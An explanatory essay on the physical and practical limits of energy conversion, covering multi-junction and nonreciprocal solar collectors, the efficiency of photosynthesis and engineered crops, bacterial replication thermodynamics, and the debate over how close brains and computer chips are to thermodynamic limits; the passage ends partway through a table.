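The Shockley–Queisser limit applies to solar cells with a single band gap. One of two well-understood ways to exceed it is to stack cells with different band gaps. The top cell absorbs blue light and lets the rest through to cells with narrower gaps, so fewer photons have too little energy to be absorbed, and less of the absorbed energy is lost as heat.

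The other is to concentrate the light. The current rises in proportion to the concentration, and the voltage rises by 26 millivolts times the natural logarithm of the concentration. At the theoretical maximum of about 46,000 times, the voltage gain is 0.28 volts. Light then reaches the cell from every direction in which the cell emits, which removes the mismatch that limited the black plate's efficiency.

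Alexis De Vos calculated the efficiency limits for stacked solar cells in 1980. The table combines his rounded figures with those of Buddhiraju and colleagues for one material and for an unlimited stack in concentrated light.

| Absorbing materials | Unconcentrated sunlight | Greatest possible concentration |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 40.7% |
| Two | 42% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 68% | 86.8% |

The two-material solar cells now nearest to mass production combine silicon with a perovskite, one of a class of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as a thin film. According to LONGi, these cells can convert at most 43 percent of the sunlight that reaches the ground into electricity.

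In ordinary sunlight, the second material adds 11 percentage points of efficiency, and all later ones together add 26. Lee calculates that even an ideal stack of 50 junctions (individual cells) would reach 84.5 percent at full concentration. The choice of materials can set a much lower limit. Lee studied a family of layered semiconductors with band gaps from 1.0 to 2.1 electronvolts. Their maximum efficiency stays near 63.4 percent however many are stacked, because photons outside that range are still wasted. After about five layers, the quality of each layer matters more than adding another.

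Such stacks are hard to make because crystals grown on top of one another need similar atomic spacing. A mismatch creates defects, which lower the voltage. This becomes a serious obstacle beyond three junctions with conventional methods. Lee's layered materials would avoid it because a manufacturer could make the layers separately and transfer them onto the stack, though the transfer can also introduce defects.

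Lenses and mirrors that concentrate sunlight must follow the Sun and cannot focus light that clouds have scattered, and the cell beneath them needs strong cooling. In 2022, the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany reached an efficiency of 47.6 percent with a four-junction cell in light concentrated 665 times.

### From a record cell to a field of panels

Silicon cells are now close to their efficiency limit. LONGi reached 28.29 percent in September 2026, and Germany's Institute for Solar Energy Research confirmed the result (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). That is 96 percent of the limit, so further research on plain silicon cells can add only about one more percentage point. LONGi's best perovskite–silicon cell, at 35.5 percent, has more room for improvement because it is at about 83 percent of its limit.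 The company's record for this type has risen from 33.9 percent in November 2023 (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*).

These are results for single cells. A panel, or module, contains many cells wired together behind glass. The difference shows in the standard record list, the Solar Cell Efficiency Tables, which a group led by Martin Green at the University of New South Wales updates twice a year. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) gives these results from the edition of July 2026:

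| Material | Best cell (area) | Best large module (area) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | 26.4% (1.9 m²) |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 19.3% (0.72 m²) |
| Perovskite on silicon | 35.2% (1 cm²) | 29.4% (1.7 m²) |

Silicon loses less than two percentage points of efficiency between cell and module, while perovskite loses almost nine. The record perovskite cell is only about two millimetres across. Over a larger area, the film is harder to keep even and free of defects, and the current has to travel further through thin conducting layers that resist it. A module also loses the light that its glass reflects and the light that falls in the gaps between cells. With mature silicon technology, these losses can be very small. One group has reported a module that kept 98.6 percent of the efficiency of its cells, which were 27 percent efficient.

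A cell's measured efficiency also depends on how the laboratory measures its area. The 28.1 percent silicon record excludes the edges of the cell, which a mask kept in shadow during the test. The highest efficiency in the July tables for a silicon cell measured over its whole area is 27.8 percent.

The most efficient solar module without lenses converts 34.4 percent of the sunlight that hits it into electricity. Its cells have three junctions, made largely from compounds of gallium and indium on germanium. According to Semiconductor Today's *Fraunhofer ISE raises its solar module efficiency record to 34.4%*, its makers adapted the cells from a design for spacecraft. The module measures 833 square centimetres, about a third larger than a sheet of A4 paper, and cells of this kind are far too expensive for ordinary solar farms.

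Modules on sale are even less efficient. *Performance Analysis of Double Perovskite-Based Solar Cells Using SCAPS-1D Simulation* (2026), a review, gives 18 to 22 percent as typical for single-crystal silicon panels. The best modules are more efficient than that. AAP's *LONGi EcoLife Series Module Top TaiyangNews Global Ranking*, a company press release, advertises a mass-produced series with an efficiency above 25 percent.

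Solar panels produce less outdoors than their rating suggests. Manufacturers rate panels at 25 °C, but a panel in full sun is often 25 or 30 degrees hotter, and silicon loses roughly 0.3 percent of its output for each degree. Dust, wiring and the equipment that converts the current for the grid might reduce output by another tenth. A panel rated at 22 percent would then deliver about 18. Solar farms also leave space between the rows so that they do not shade each other. If panels cover 45 percent of the ground, the farm turns about 8 percent of the sunlight falling on its land into electricity, which is still several times what most crops store by photosynthesis. Much of the drop from 18 to 8 percent reflects the price of land and panels, since an owner with little land could place the rows closer together and accept some shading.

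### Can a collector stop sending light back?

Even an unlimited stack of ideal cells in fully concentrated light can turn at most 86.8 percent of the sunlight's energy into work, 6.5 points below the Landsberg limit. The cells lose the difference by emitting light back towards the Sun. Ordinary materials cannot avoid this loss because they are reciprocal, meaning that light able to travel one way along a path can also travel back. A reciprocal surface that absorbs well at a given wavelength and angle must emit equally well at that wavelength and angle, a rule known as Kirchhoff's law of thermal radiation. Buddhiraju and colleagues give 86.8 percent as the highest efficiency for any reciprocal system.

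However, an optical circulator can break reciprocity without violating the second law of thermodynamics. In a circulator with three openings, light that enters at A leaves through B, but light that enters at B leaves through C instead of returning to A. Light that enters at C leaves through A. One common type uses a magnetised material that rotates the polarisation of light, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. The polarisation rotates in the same direction whichever way the light travels, so filters can send outgoing and returning light along different paths. Fibre-optic networks already use circulators, though only over narrow bands of wavelength.

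Buddhiraju and colleagues describe an ideal solar engine that Harald Ries designed using circulators. Concentrated sunlight passes through a circulator and heats a black absorber, which drives a perfect engine. The circulator sends the light that this absorber emits to a second, cooler absorber with its own engine. Light from the second absorber goes to a third, and so on. Only the last and coolest absorber radiates back to the Sun, so very little energy is lost.

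With many stages, each absorber is cooler than the previous one by a tiny amount dT. It takes in 4σT³dT more power than it passes on, and its engine turns a share 1 − Tc/T of that into work. Summed over all the stages from Th down to Tc, the work is

σ(Th⁴ − Tc⁴) − (4/3)σTc(Th³ − Tc³)

which is exactly the Landsberg result. One stage gives the 85.4 percent of the simple black absorber. Two already give 90.0 percent, according to Raizen, Barr and Helal (2026), in *Photonic Maxwell's demon as an energy resource*, and more stages come as close to 93.3 percent as the builder likes. Wright calls such schemes an "existence proof": the design may be clumsy, but it establishes that no law of physics forbids a collector from approaching the limit.

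Solar cells could use the same principle. *Nonreciprocity in transmission mode with planar structures for arbitrarily polarized light* (2024) describes a stack in which each cell absorbs light from above and emits only downwards, so that the next cell can use it. Lee finds that a single cell would gain almost nothing, because there is no cell beneath it to catch the light. Even a perfect stack would produce only about 7 percent more electricity, with efficiency rising from 86.8 to 93.3 percent. Adding a second material to a silicon panel increases output far more and is much easier.

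Raizen and colleagues propose a box, not yet built, that would trap light without magnets. Its walls admit wavelengths shorter than 1,600 nanometres, which include about 90 percent of the energy in sunlight, and reflect longer ones. A black surface inside absorbs the light and glows mostly at the longer wavelengths, so the walls trap the radiation until a solar cell uses it. At 1,200 kelvins, 5.5 percent of the glow would still have wavelengths short enough to escape. Raizen and colleagues describe the Landsberg limit as the ideal towards which such a box could move. But the mirrors are reciprocal, and converting visible light to infrared creates entropy, so the ceiling of 86.8 percent should still apply.

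Experiments on one-way emission and absorption have made progress, but at wavelengths far from those of sunlight. Researchers usually measure the effect as the difference between the fraction of light a surface absorbs and the amount it emits as a fraction of a black surface's emission, at the same wavelength and angle. This difference is zero for ordinary materials and would be close to one for an ideal one-way absorber. *Observation of Strong Nonreciprocal Thermal Emission* (2025) reports a difference as high as 0.43 for a specially structured material in a magnetic field.

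Most such devices have worked for only one polarisation, whereas sunlight contains both, and have needed fields of about 1 to 3 teslas, comparable to those in a hospital MRI scanner. Christiansen, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of dual-polarization nonreciprocal thermal emission at moderate magnetic fields*, addressed both problems with tiny germanium pillars on a layer of indium arsenide. With a 0.48-tesla permanent magnet, they obtained the same difference in both polarisations, but it was only 0.035. The effect appeared at a wavelength of 16.6 micrometres, about thirty times the wavelength at which sunlight is brightest. *Magneto-optic perturbation theory for near-complete violation of Kirchhoff's law of thermal emission* (2026) presents a calculated design for an almost ideal one-way emitter that needs just 0.05 teslas. A solar collector would need that performance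 across the whole visible and near-infrared spectrum, in materials that absorb almost no light except where it does useful work.

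## Why do living things capture and use so little of the energy available?

The biosphere turns only about 0.1 percent of the solar power at the Earth's surface into chemical energy, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. Much of that surface is open ocean, desert or ice, but even a field of crops rarely stores more than 1 percent of the sunlight it receives over a year, while a solar farm converts about 8 percent to electricity.

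Photosynthesis makes up for this by covering a vast area. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* estimates that it captures about 130 trillion watts worldwide, more than six times humanity's energy use. Unlike solar panels, leaves also build and repair themselves. Natural selection has favoured plants that survive and reproduce, whether or not they use light efficiently.

### From sunlight to sugar

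Photosynthesis uses light to make sugar from carbon dioxide and water. Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated the minimum energy loss at each step. Their figures assume a leaf at 30 °C in air with 387 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the level in 2009.

The losses differ between C3 and C4 plants. C3 plants, which include wheat, rice, potatoes and soybeans, first build carbon dioxide into a molecule with three carbon atoms. C4 plants, such as maize, sorghum and sugar cane, first build it into a molecule with four.

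| What happens to 100 units of sunlight | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelengths the leaf cannot use | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Reflected or passed through | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excess energy of bluer photons, lost as heat | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Lost in turning the captured energy into sugar | 24.6 | 28.7 |
| Photorespiration | 6.1 | 0 |
| Respiration | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Stored as biomass | 4.6 | 6.0 |

The first three losses resemble those of a solar cell. Leaves use mainly visible light, between 400 and 700 nanometres, and absorb about 90 percent of it.

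Making sugar loses more energy than any other step inside the leaf. Plants have two kinds of light-driven unit, called photosystems, that work in series, so moving each electron takes two photons. Converting one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar takes four electrons and therefore at least eight photons. Eight moles of red photons carry about 1,400 kilojoules, but the sugar made with them holds only 477, or about a third. More than half of this loss is thermodynamic, because a photosystem can convert at most 63 percent of a red photon's energy into work. C4 plants need at least twelve photons because they use extra energy to concentrate carbon dioxide, so only about 23 percent of the photons' energy ends up in the sugar.

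A C3 plant then loses almost half of the remaining energy to photorespiration, which begins when an enzyme picks up oxygen instead of carbon dioxide. Finally, a plant burns at least 30 percent of its sugar in respiration, to grow and to keep its cells working.

The remaining 4.6 and 6.0 percent are upper limits for plants with today's chemistry. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, put the limit for making glucose, before these later losses, at about 12 percent. The C3 limit depends on the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008), an earlier version of the analysis, found that the advantage of C4 plants would disappear near 700 parts per million.

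### What real crops store

During rapid growth, crops can come fairly close to these ceilings. Blankenship and colleagues give top short-term efficiencies of 3.5 percent for C3 plants and 4.3 percent for C4. *Improving crop yield potential* gives about 2 percent for C3 crops and 3 percent for C4 crops in favourable conditions. Efficiency over a full year is lower still, partly because a field stores no energy while it is bare or dormant.

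Solar panels produce electricity, which is harder to store than sugar, so Blankenship and colleagues compared crops with panels used to split water and make hydrogen. With the panels of 2011, such a system would have stored about 10 or 11 percent of a year's sunlight, still about ten times as much as a crop does.

In a soybean field in Illinois, Zhu and colleagues found that the leaves intercepted 89 percent of the visible light over the season and turned 3.2 percent of that energy into biomass, of which 60 percent was seed. The seeds therefore stored 1.7 percent of the energy in the visible light, or about 0.8 percent of the energy in all the sunlight that fell on the field while the crop was growing. Breeders have little left to gain from catching more light or moving more biomass into seed, so Zhu and colleagues look to better photosynthesis or a longer growing season. *Miscanthus × giganteus*,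 a tall C4 grass grown for fuel, converts light about as well as maize, but it produced 60 percent more biomass in the American Midwest because its leaves covered the ground four weeks earlier and lasted four weeks longer.

Much of the shortfall during the season comes from bright light. A leaf's photosynthesis speeds up with the light until about a quarter of full sunlight, then levels off as its enzymes reach their top speed. In dim light, a leaf can use more than 80 percent of the photons it absorbs. At half of full sunlight it may use only 25 percent, and in full sun less than 10 percent. Blankenship and colleagues estimate a smaller loss in full sun, up to 80 percent of the energy absorbed. The leaf has to turn this excess into heat before it damages the photosystems, while the leaves below are short of light. Paler or steeper upper leaves would let more light through to them.

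Water sets another limit. Carbon dioxide enters a leaf through pores that also let water vapour out. In a brightly lit C3 leaf, the carbon dioxide concentration inside the cells where sugar is made is only about half that of the outside air. Widening the pores would speed up photosynthesis by less and less, while water loss would keep rising in proportion. Nutrients can also limit photosynthesis, which depends on large amounts of nitrogen-containing protein. Irrigation and nitrogen fertiliser can both raise a crop's efficiency substantially.

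### Rubisco's trade-off

Nearly all the carbon in plants enters through one enzyme, Rubisco. *Feeding from the sun* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most abundant protein in the world. Plants need so much of it because it is slow. Each active site processes only a few molecules of carbon dioxide per second, while many other enzymes carry out hundreds or thousands of reactions in that time.

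Rubisco also reacts with oxygen, which is about 500 times as common in air as carbon dioxide. This reaction produces a two-carbon molecule that the plant cannot use directly and that can interfere with photosynthesis. To recycle two of these molecules, the plant moves them through three compartments of the cell and loses one carbon atom as carbon dioxide. Recycling also releases ammonia, which takes more energy to recapture. Long and colleagues cite estimates that this process, called photorespiration, reduces the productivity of American soybeans by 36 percent and wheat by 20 percent, with larger losses in hot, dry regions.

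A form of Rubisco that binds carbon dioxide more tightly reacts with oxygen less often, but it also works more slowly. C3 plants have a fairly selective form and compensate for its slowness by making more of it, which takes a lot of nitrogen. C4 plants pump carbon dioxide into the inner cells that contain their Rubisco, so the enzyme rarely reacts with oxygen. The pumping accounts for the four extra photons they need.

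Changing light causes a further loss. When a shaded leaf comes into the sun, its Rubisco takes time to become active. Even when photosynthesis is fastest, only about 80 percent of the enzyme is active.

### Efficient parts, wasteful wholes

Some of the machinery inside cells wastes almost nothing. In dim light, nearly every photon a photosystem absorbs can move an electron. Another example is ATP synthase, which makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Protons flowing through a membrane turn the enzyme's rotor, making three ATP molecules per full turn. The enzyme can also run in reverse, splitting ATP to turn the rotor the other way.

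In the late 1990s, Japanese researchers fixed the ATP-splitting part of the enzyme to a glass surface and attached a long filament to its shaft. Each molecule of ATP drove the shaft through a third of a turn. Dragging the filament that far through the water took about 8 × 10^-20 joules, nearly all the energy the ATP had released.

Such an enzyme comes closest to reversibility when the push from its fuel barely exceeds the load. Like a heat engine near the Carnot limit, it then produces net output very slowly. A cell that needs ATP quickly must push harder and waste more energy. Some protons also leak back through the membrane without turning a rotor.

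Losses compound along a chain of processes, so ten steps that are each 90 percent efficient pass on only 35 percent of the energy. Muscle has fewer stages but larger losses. Burning a mole of glucose releases about 2,870 kilojoules of usable energy, and a cell can store roughly 1,500 of these in ATP. A working muscle turns at most about half of the energy in ATP into movement, so at most about a quarter of the original energy becomes work. A cyclist who delivers 200 watts to the pedals therefore uses food energy at 800 watts or more. A muscle holding a weight motionless uses ATP but does no mechanical work.

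An animal uses most of the energy in its food for things other than movement. A 70-kilogram adult might eat 10 megajoules of food a day, and climbing 20 metres of stairs takes about 14 kilojoules of work against gravity, or 0.14 percent of that. Much of the rest goes into pumping ions across membranes, replacing worn-out proteins and keeping organs running, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Judged as an engine, an animal is inefficient, but it would die if these processes stopped.

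### How much heat must a bacterium give off?

Copying itself is the one task that every living lineage has to perform. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England estimated the least heat that this task requires. His argument starts from the fact that any sequence of molecular collisions can, in principle, happen in reverse. A sequence that gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its reverse. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this to whole organisms:

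ΔS/k ≥ ln(p₁₂/p₂₁)

Here ΔS is the total entropy created, p₁₂ is the probability that one bacterium becomes two in a given time, and p₂₁ is the probability that two become one again, with the second turning back into food. Because the reverse process is extremely unlikely, growth must create a lot of entropy.

England estimated the minimum heat using the bonds that hold proteins together. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion of them, and each would take around 600 years to break by itself in water. He assumed that a cell is even less likely to turn back into its food than to have all these bonds break within a 20-minute division. On that assumption, the bacterium must give off at least 42 kT of heat per bond. The measured figure is about 220 kT, less than six times the minimum. For the whole cell, each division releases about 1.5 billionths of a joule, against a minimum of about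 0.3 billionths.

Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the underlying relation by a different method and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but disputes how people apply it to life. Death is not growth in reverse, because a dead bacterium does not turn back into sugar and oxygen, so England's result does not link an organism's heat directly to its rates of growth and death, as many readers thought. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation. Putting that rate into the formula gives a minimum dissipation of 7.6 kT for the whole cell, less than the roughly 20 kT released by splitting a single ATP molecule. The bacterium actually dissipates tens of billions of times more than this minimum, so the bound is too loose to be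 useful.

England's own estimate doesn't use death rates, but it assumes that bond-breaking is more likely than a true reversal of copying. Kolchinsky points out that no law guarantees this. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that can copy itself in some experiments, the reverse of the copying reaction can take as little as a minute per unit of the chain, while water takes about four years to break the same link.

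The assumption is more plausible for a whole bacterium, but the factor of six is still only a rough estimate. In a draft with the same title, England (2012) estimated the reverse probability differently and got a factor of less than three. The ratio also does not measure how much of its food a bacterium uses. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* overstated the efficiency of replication by calling it "nearly as efficient as possible". England noted that the second law would allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat. The speed of its chemical reactions, including those that assemble proteins, probably limits its growth much more.

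### Does evolution find the best design?

Researchers dispute the argument that billions of years of selection must have brought the human brain close to the physical limit. Photosynthesis is a clearer test of this argument, which people sometimes make about organisms in general.

Some evidence does suggest that photosynthesis is finely tuned. In dim light, healthy leaves of many species, young or old, come close to their theoretical maximum efficiency. Plants have also evolved C4 photosynthesis independently more than 60 times, so selection can produce a complicated improvement if each step towards it is useful.

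Other apparent flaws make sense if the goal is reproduction. Each photosystem draws on hundreds of pigment molecules, which catch far more light than the plant can use at midday. In the wild, this can still help the plant by leaving less light for competitors, but in a field of a single crop it mostly lowers the yield. *E. coli* has to cope with many environments, so it cannot be perfectly suited to any one of them.

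But some flaws are hard to explain as trade-offs. The two photosystems absorb nearly the same wavelengths, so they compete for photons. Blankenship and colleagues estimate that this cuts efficiency almost in half compared with a pair that absorbed different parts of the spectrum, as the layers of a two-material solar cell do. They suggest part of the inefficiency comes from "legacy biochemistry", which photosynthetic organisms inherited from ancestors that did not use light.

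Rubisco has a similar history. It evolved when the air contained almost no oxygen, so its side reaction with oxygen did little harm. By the time oxygen became plentiful, the cycle of reactions around Rubisco supplied the raw materials for much of the cell's chemistry. Long and colleagues describe an alternative cycle, assembled in a test tube from 17 enzymes, that was about five times as efficient. A plant with only half of those enzymes would probably gain nothing, so natural selection could not easily produce the new cycle. Biologists call this a local optimum, meaning a design that every small change makes worse, even though a larger change could improve it.

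Plants also lag behind changes in their surroundings. Over the past 400,000 years the air held an average of about 220 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but it now holds more than 420. Zhu and colleagues argue that plants have had little time to adapt, so their mix of enzymes still suits the older air.

Selection therefore seems good at refining a design but poor at replacing one. The low efficiency of leaves is weak evidence about what engineers could achieve, since engineers can abandon a design and start again. A single nearly perfect enzyme is equally weak evidence that a whole organism is close to any limit.

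### Can engineers improve a leaf?

In the past ten years, at least four genetic approaches to improving photosynthesis have raised productivity in field trials, though each trial took place at a single site. Long and colleagues recall that the prevailing view before then was that selection and plant breeding had already made photosynthesis as good as it could be, so adding a few genes should not help.

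| Change | Crop | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Faster recovery from bright light | Soybean | About 25% more seed |
| Shortcut for photorespiration | Tobacco | 20–37% higher yield |
| Shortcut for photorespiration | Potato | 30% more tuber mass |
| Faster recycling of the molecule that Rubisco uses | Tobacco | 39% more dry matter |

The soybean trial addressed a loss that occurs whenever a leaf passes from sun to shade. In bright light, the leaf turns on a protective process that sheds excess energy as heat. When a cloud or another leaf blocks the sun, this process takes minutes to switch off, so the leaf keeps shedding energy it could now use. The researchers added extra copies of three genes to make the protection switch off faster. According to *Bioengineering Proves Better Photosynthesis Increases Crop Yields*, from FFAR, a foundation that supports agricultural research, yields rose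 by more than 20 percent with no effect on seed quality. Genetic Literacy Project's *Soybean yields in Africa are 50 per cent less than global average* (2022) gives an average gain of 25 percent and a maximum of 33 percent.

Stephen Long, one of the researchers, cautioned in an announcement by RIPE, the project behind the trial, that the gains depended strongly on the environment. He said it was critical to find out whether they could be repeated elsewhere.

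A photorespiration bypass breaks down the unwanted two-carbon molecule inside the chloroplast, the compartment where photosynthesis happens. In most versions, this releases carbon dioxide close to Rubisco, which can use it again. The version in the tobacco trial added an enzyme from algae and partly blocked the molecule's normal exit from the chloroplast. The potato gain came from plants grown through a heatwave, when photorespiration is at its worst.

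*Shortcutting photorespiration* (Meacham-Hensold, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews the bypasses tried so far, which have had mixed results. Two designs made rice grow better but set fewer seeds, and the yield of one varied from season to season. In tobacco, a bypass that acted in a different cell compartment killed patches of leaf. The newest design releases no carbon dioxide, so the plant has none to recapture, and researchers reported in 2025 that it raised rice yields.

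It is also unclear why some of the bypasses work. Thale cress, a small weed common in laboratories, grew better with an early version, but a gas measurement did not show the expected change in photorespiration. Malate, a by-product of the shortcut, may have left the chloroplast and fed growth elsewhere. Katherine Meacham-Hensold told the Institute for Genomic Biology at the University of Illinois that laboratories share the problem of linking yield gains precisely to the new pathways. Her review calls for trials at many locations, run as plant breeders run them. The reported gains show that crops can be improved, but how much farmers would gain will remain unknown until those trials are done.

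An experiment that Zhu and colleagues point to suggests that most of a gain in photosynthesis can reach the harvest. When soybeans grew in open air enriched to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, leaf photosynthesis rose by about 23 percent and seed yield by 15 percent. This is evidence against an older objection that extra photosynthesis would be wasted because yield depends on how much sugar the seeds can take up. The test is imperfect because the extra carbon dioxide also lets plants narrow their pores and save water.

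Improving Rubisco itself has been harder. Adding more of it raised productivity in field trials of rice and sorghum but required more nitrogen. Attempts to design a better version from its known structure have mostly failed. Researchers have had more success creating random mutants and growing them in bacteria that need a working Rubisco to survive. Some of the resulting variants are better all round. Nearly all of this work has used Rubisco from microbes, because the plant enzyme needs many helper proteins to assemble. Improving one property can also worsen another. When researchers used machine learning to design heat-resistant versions of the enzyme that switches Rubisco on, the most heat-resistant ones were less active at normal temperatures.

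These gains are all relative, so a 25 percent improvement would raise a crop that stores 1 percent of the year's sunlight to 1.25 percent. If engineers could remove photorespiration entirely, without any disadvantage to the plant, the C3 design ceiling would rise from 4.6 percent to nearly 9. Blankenship and colleagues propose a more radical change, replacing one of the two photosystems with a bacterial type that absorbs infrared light out to about 1,100 nanometres. The plant could then use roughly twice as many of the Sun's photons, but its enzymes would have to work much faster to keep up in full sunlight.

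## Which practical limits can better engineering remove?

Whether engineers can remove a shortfall depends on its cause, which may be the laws of physics, the choice of design, cost, or a design inherited from the past. For example, they can give a crop a better chemical pathway, but they cannot reduce the entropy of sunlight.

### Four causes of a shortfall

Physical law makes every solar collector lose at least 6.7 percent of the light's energy when the surroundings are at 300 kelvins. This limit applies to solar cells, steam engines and any device yet to be invented.

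Other limits apply to only one design. Silicon solar cells cannot exceed 29.4 percent efficiency, but adding a second material gets round that limit. The limit on present computer chips is also specific to their design. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that such chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. These chips use energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Each switch needs at least ten times the Landauer limit, because random heat would otherwise flip the bits, and even a simple multiplication takes dozens of switches. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has in graphics chips, the industry would use up a 200-fold gain in about 21 years.

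The estimate covers digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. It is a limit on that type of design, because it excludes reversible computers, which recover part of that energy.

Cost can keep efficiency low even when a better design exists. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. A chip that used half the power would have saved the buyer $1,500, so it was worth only 5 percent more. If electricity became ten times as expensive, the same improvement would be worth half the price of the chip.

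A plant's two photosystems absorb some of the same colours of light, which is an inherited flaw. Engineers can avoid this overlap in a solar collector by choosing materials that absorb different colours.

### Is the human brain close to a limit?

It is often hard to tell which of these causes is responsible. A long argument about the human brain depended largely on this question.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. He blamed the way nerve cells signal. A nerve cell sends a pulse by letting ions (charged atoms) through its membrane, and must then pump thousands of them back across each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. On this view, the brain wastes energy because of its inherited design, even though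 some of the enzymes that power it are almost perfectly efficient.

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience, disagreed. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for an irreversible computer of its size. Irreversible computers, which include brains and ordinary chips, turn the energy of each signal into heat.

Cannell began with reliability. If a bit is stored with energy E, heat flips it with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), so a bit stored with only the Landauer energy would be useless. At room temperature, keeping the error rate to one in a hundred takes about 0.12 electronvolts. Near-perfect reliability takes about 1 electronvolt, more than fifty times the Landauer limit.

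Cannell then treated each nerve fibre as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each using one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. By this estimate, the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt. The synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, need a similar amount. He compared a synapse's work to multiplying two numbers and calculated that eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. He estimated the brain's total power at about 10 watts, so he saw little room for improvement. A smaller brain would have shorter wires but also less surface to lose heat through.

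The pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil (2023) replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics requires none of this. Keeping a bit stable may take 1 electronvolt, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and needs to give off only kT ln 2 as heat. Digitally multiplying two eight-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, which requires giving off about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's figures imply about 6,000 electronvolts for the same task in a synapse. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

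Cannell answered that recovering the energy requires a reversible computer, which his argument had excluded and which might never be practical. He also accepted that he should have been more careful to say "limits for conventional computation". The disagreement was partly about different limits, since Cannell meant the limit for irreversible computers and his critic meant the physical limit. The brain could be close to the limit for irreversible computers and still be thousands of times less efficient than physics allows.

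Cannell argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that Yudkowsky's complaint about ion pumps makes sense only as a comparison with other conventional machines. But Yudkowsky had written of "the thermodynamic limit", which suggests he was comparing them with the physical limit.

Some of the disagreement was about physics. Wires in real chips lose about as much energy as Cannell's tiles predict, and he took this as support for his model. The physicist Steven Byrnes explained the match differently in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire. Chipmakers use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires because that is by far the easiest way to build a chip. Since the loss rises with the square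 of the voltage, the wires lose roughly half a million times as much energy as they need to.

A tiny voltage converter beside every transistor would avoid most of the energy loss in a chip's wires. So would a switch that worked at a lower voltage, such as a microscopic mechanical arm carrying the charge of many electrons. Researchers have demonstrated some of these ideas in the laboratory, but Byrnes doubts that anyone will soon make them cheaply and reliably by the billion. If he is right, cost and manufacturing keep the wires in chips from being more efficient.

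*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes another objection, raised in a contest to check Cannell's work. The entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying up to 160 billion bits per second would lose about 0.06 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit for each millimetre, which is below Cannell's minimum of about 10. The tile model therefore cannot be right for metal conductors in general. But the cable is far too thick to fit in a chip or a brain, so a stricter limit might still apply to very fine wires.

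The organiser, a layman in these subjects, at first found Cannell's case persuasive. He ended up much more sceptical, though he still thought many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible. The physicist David Wolpert had earlier said he expected signalling along a nerve fibre to be very far from the theoretical limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020).

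Cannell's conclusion could still be roughly right for conventional computers. He estimated that a graphics chip needs about 30 times as much power as a brain to do a similar amount of computing. If chips can improve 200-fold, as Ho and colleagues think, the brain's efficiency would be within about a factor of ten of the same limit. But this depends on how much computing the brain does, and estimates of that differ enormously.

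Reversible computing has also advanced since Cannell wrote that almost nobody was working on it. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip can run its calculations backwards instead of erasing the inputs. It also changes its voltages gradually, so some of the energy flows back to the power supply. Like a heat engine, it wastes less energy when it runs slowly. Engineers could make up for the low speed by packing more chips together, at extra cost. A saving of 30 percent is tiny compared with what theory permits, but it shows that chips don't have to be designed to compute irreversibly.

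### Can energy use grow when efficiency cannot?

A comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that, however efficient the brain is, someone could build an artificial one the size of a factory. A similar reply applies to the philosopher Magnus Vinding's argument about growth.

Vinding (2021) pointed out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many machines already work at a large fraction of their maximum possible efficiency. Electric pumps and motors reach about 90 percent and the best solar panels more than 40 percent, so neither can become ten times more efficient. The physicist Tom Murphy made the same point in *Can Economic Growth Last* (2011), where he noted that a device that is 50 percent efficient can at best double its output. The room for improvement varies widely, though, and depends on the assumptions behind each limit.

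| Machine | Efficiency | Ceiling | Greatest gain | What the ceiling assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 90% | 100% | 1.1 times | Only conservation of energy |
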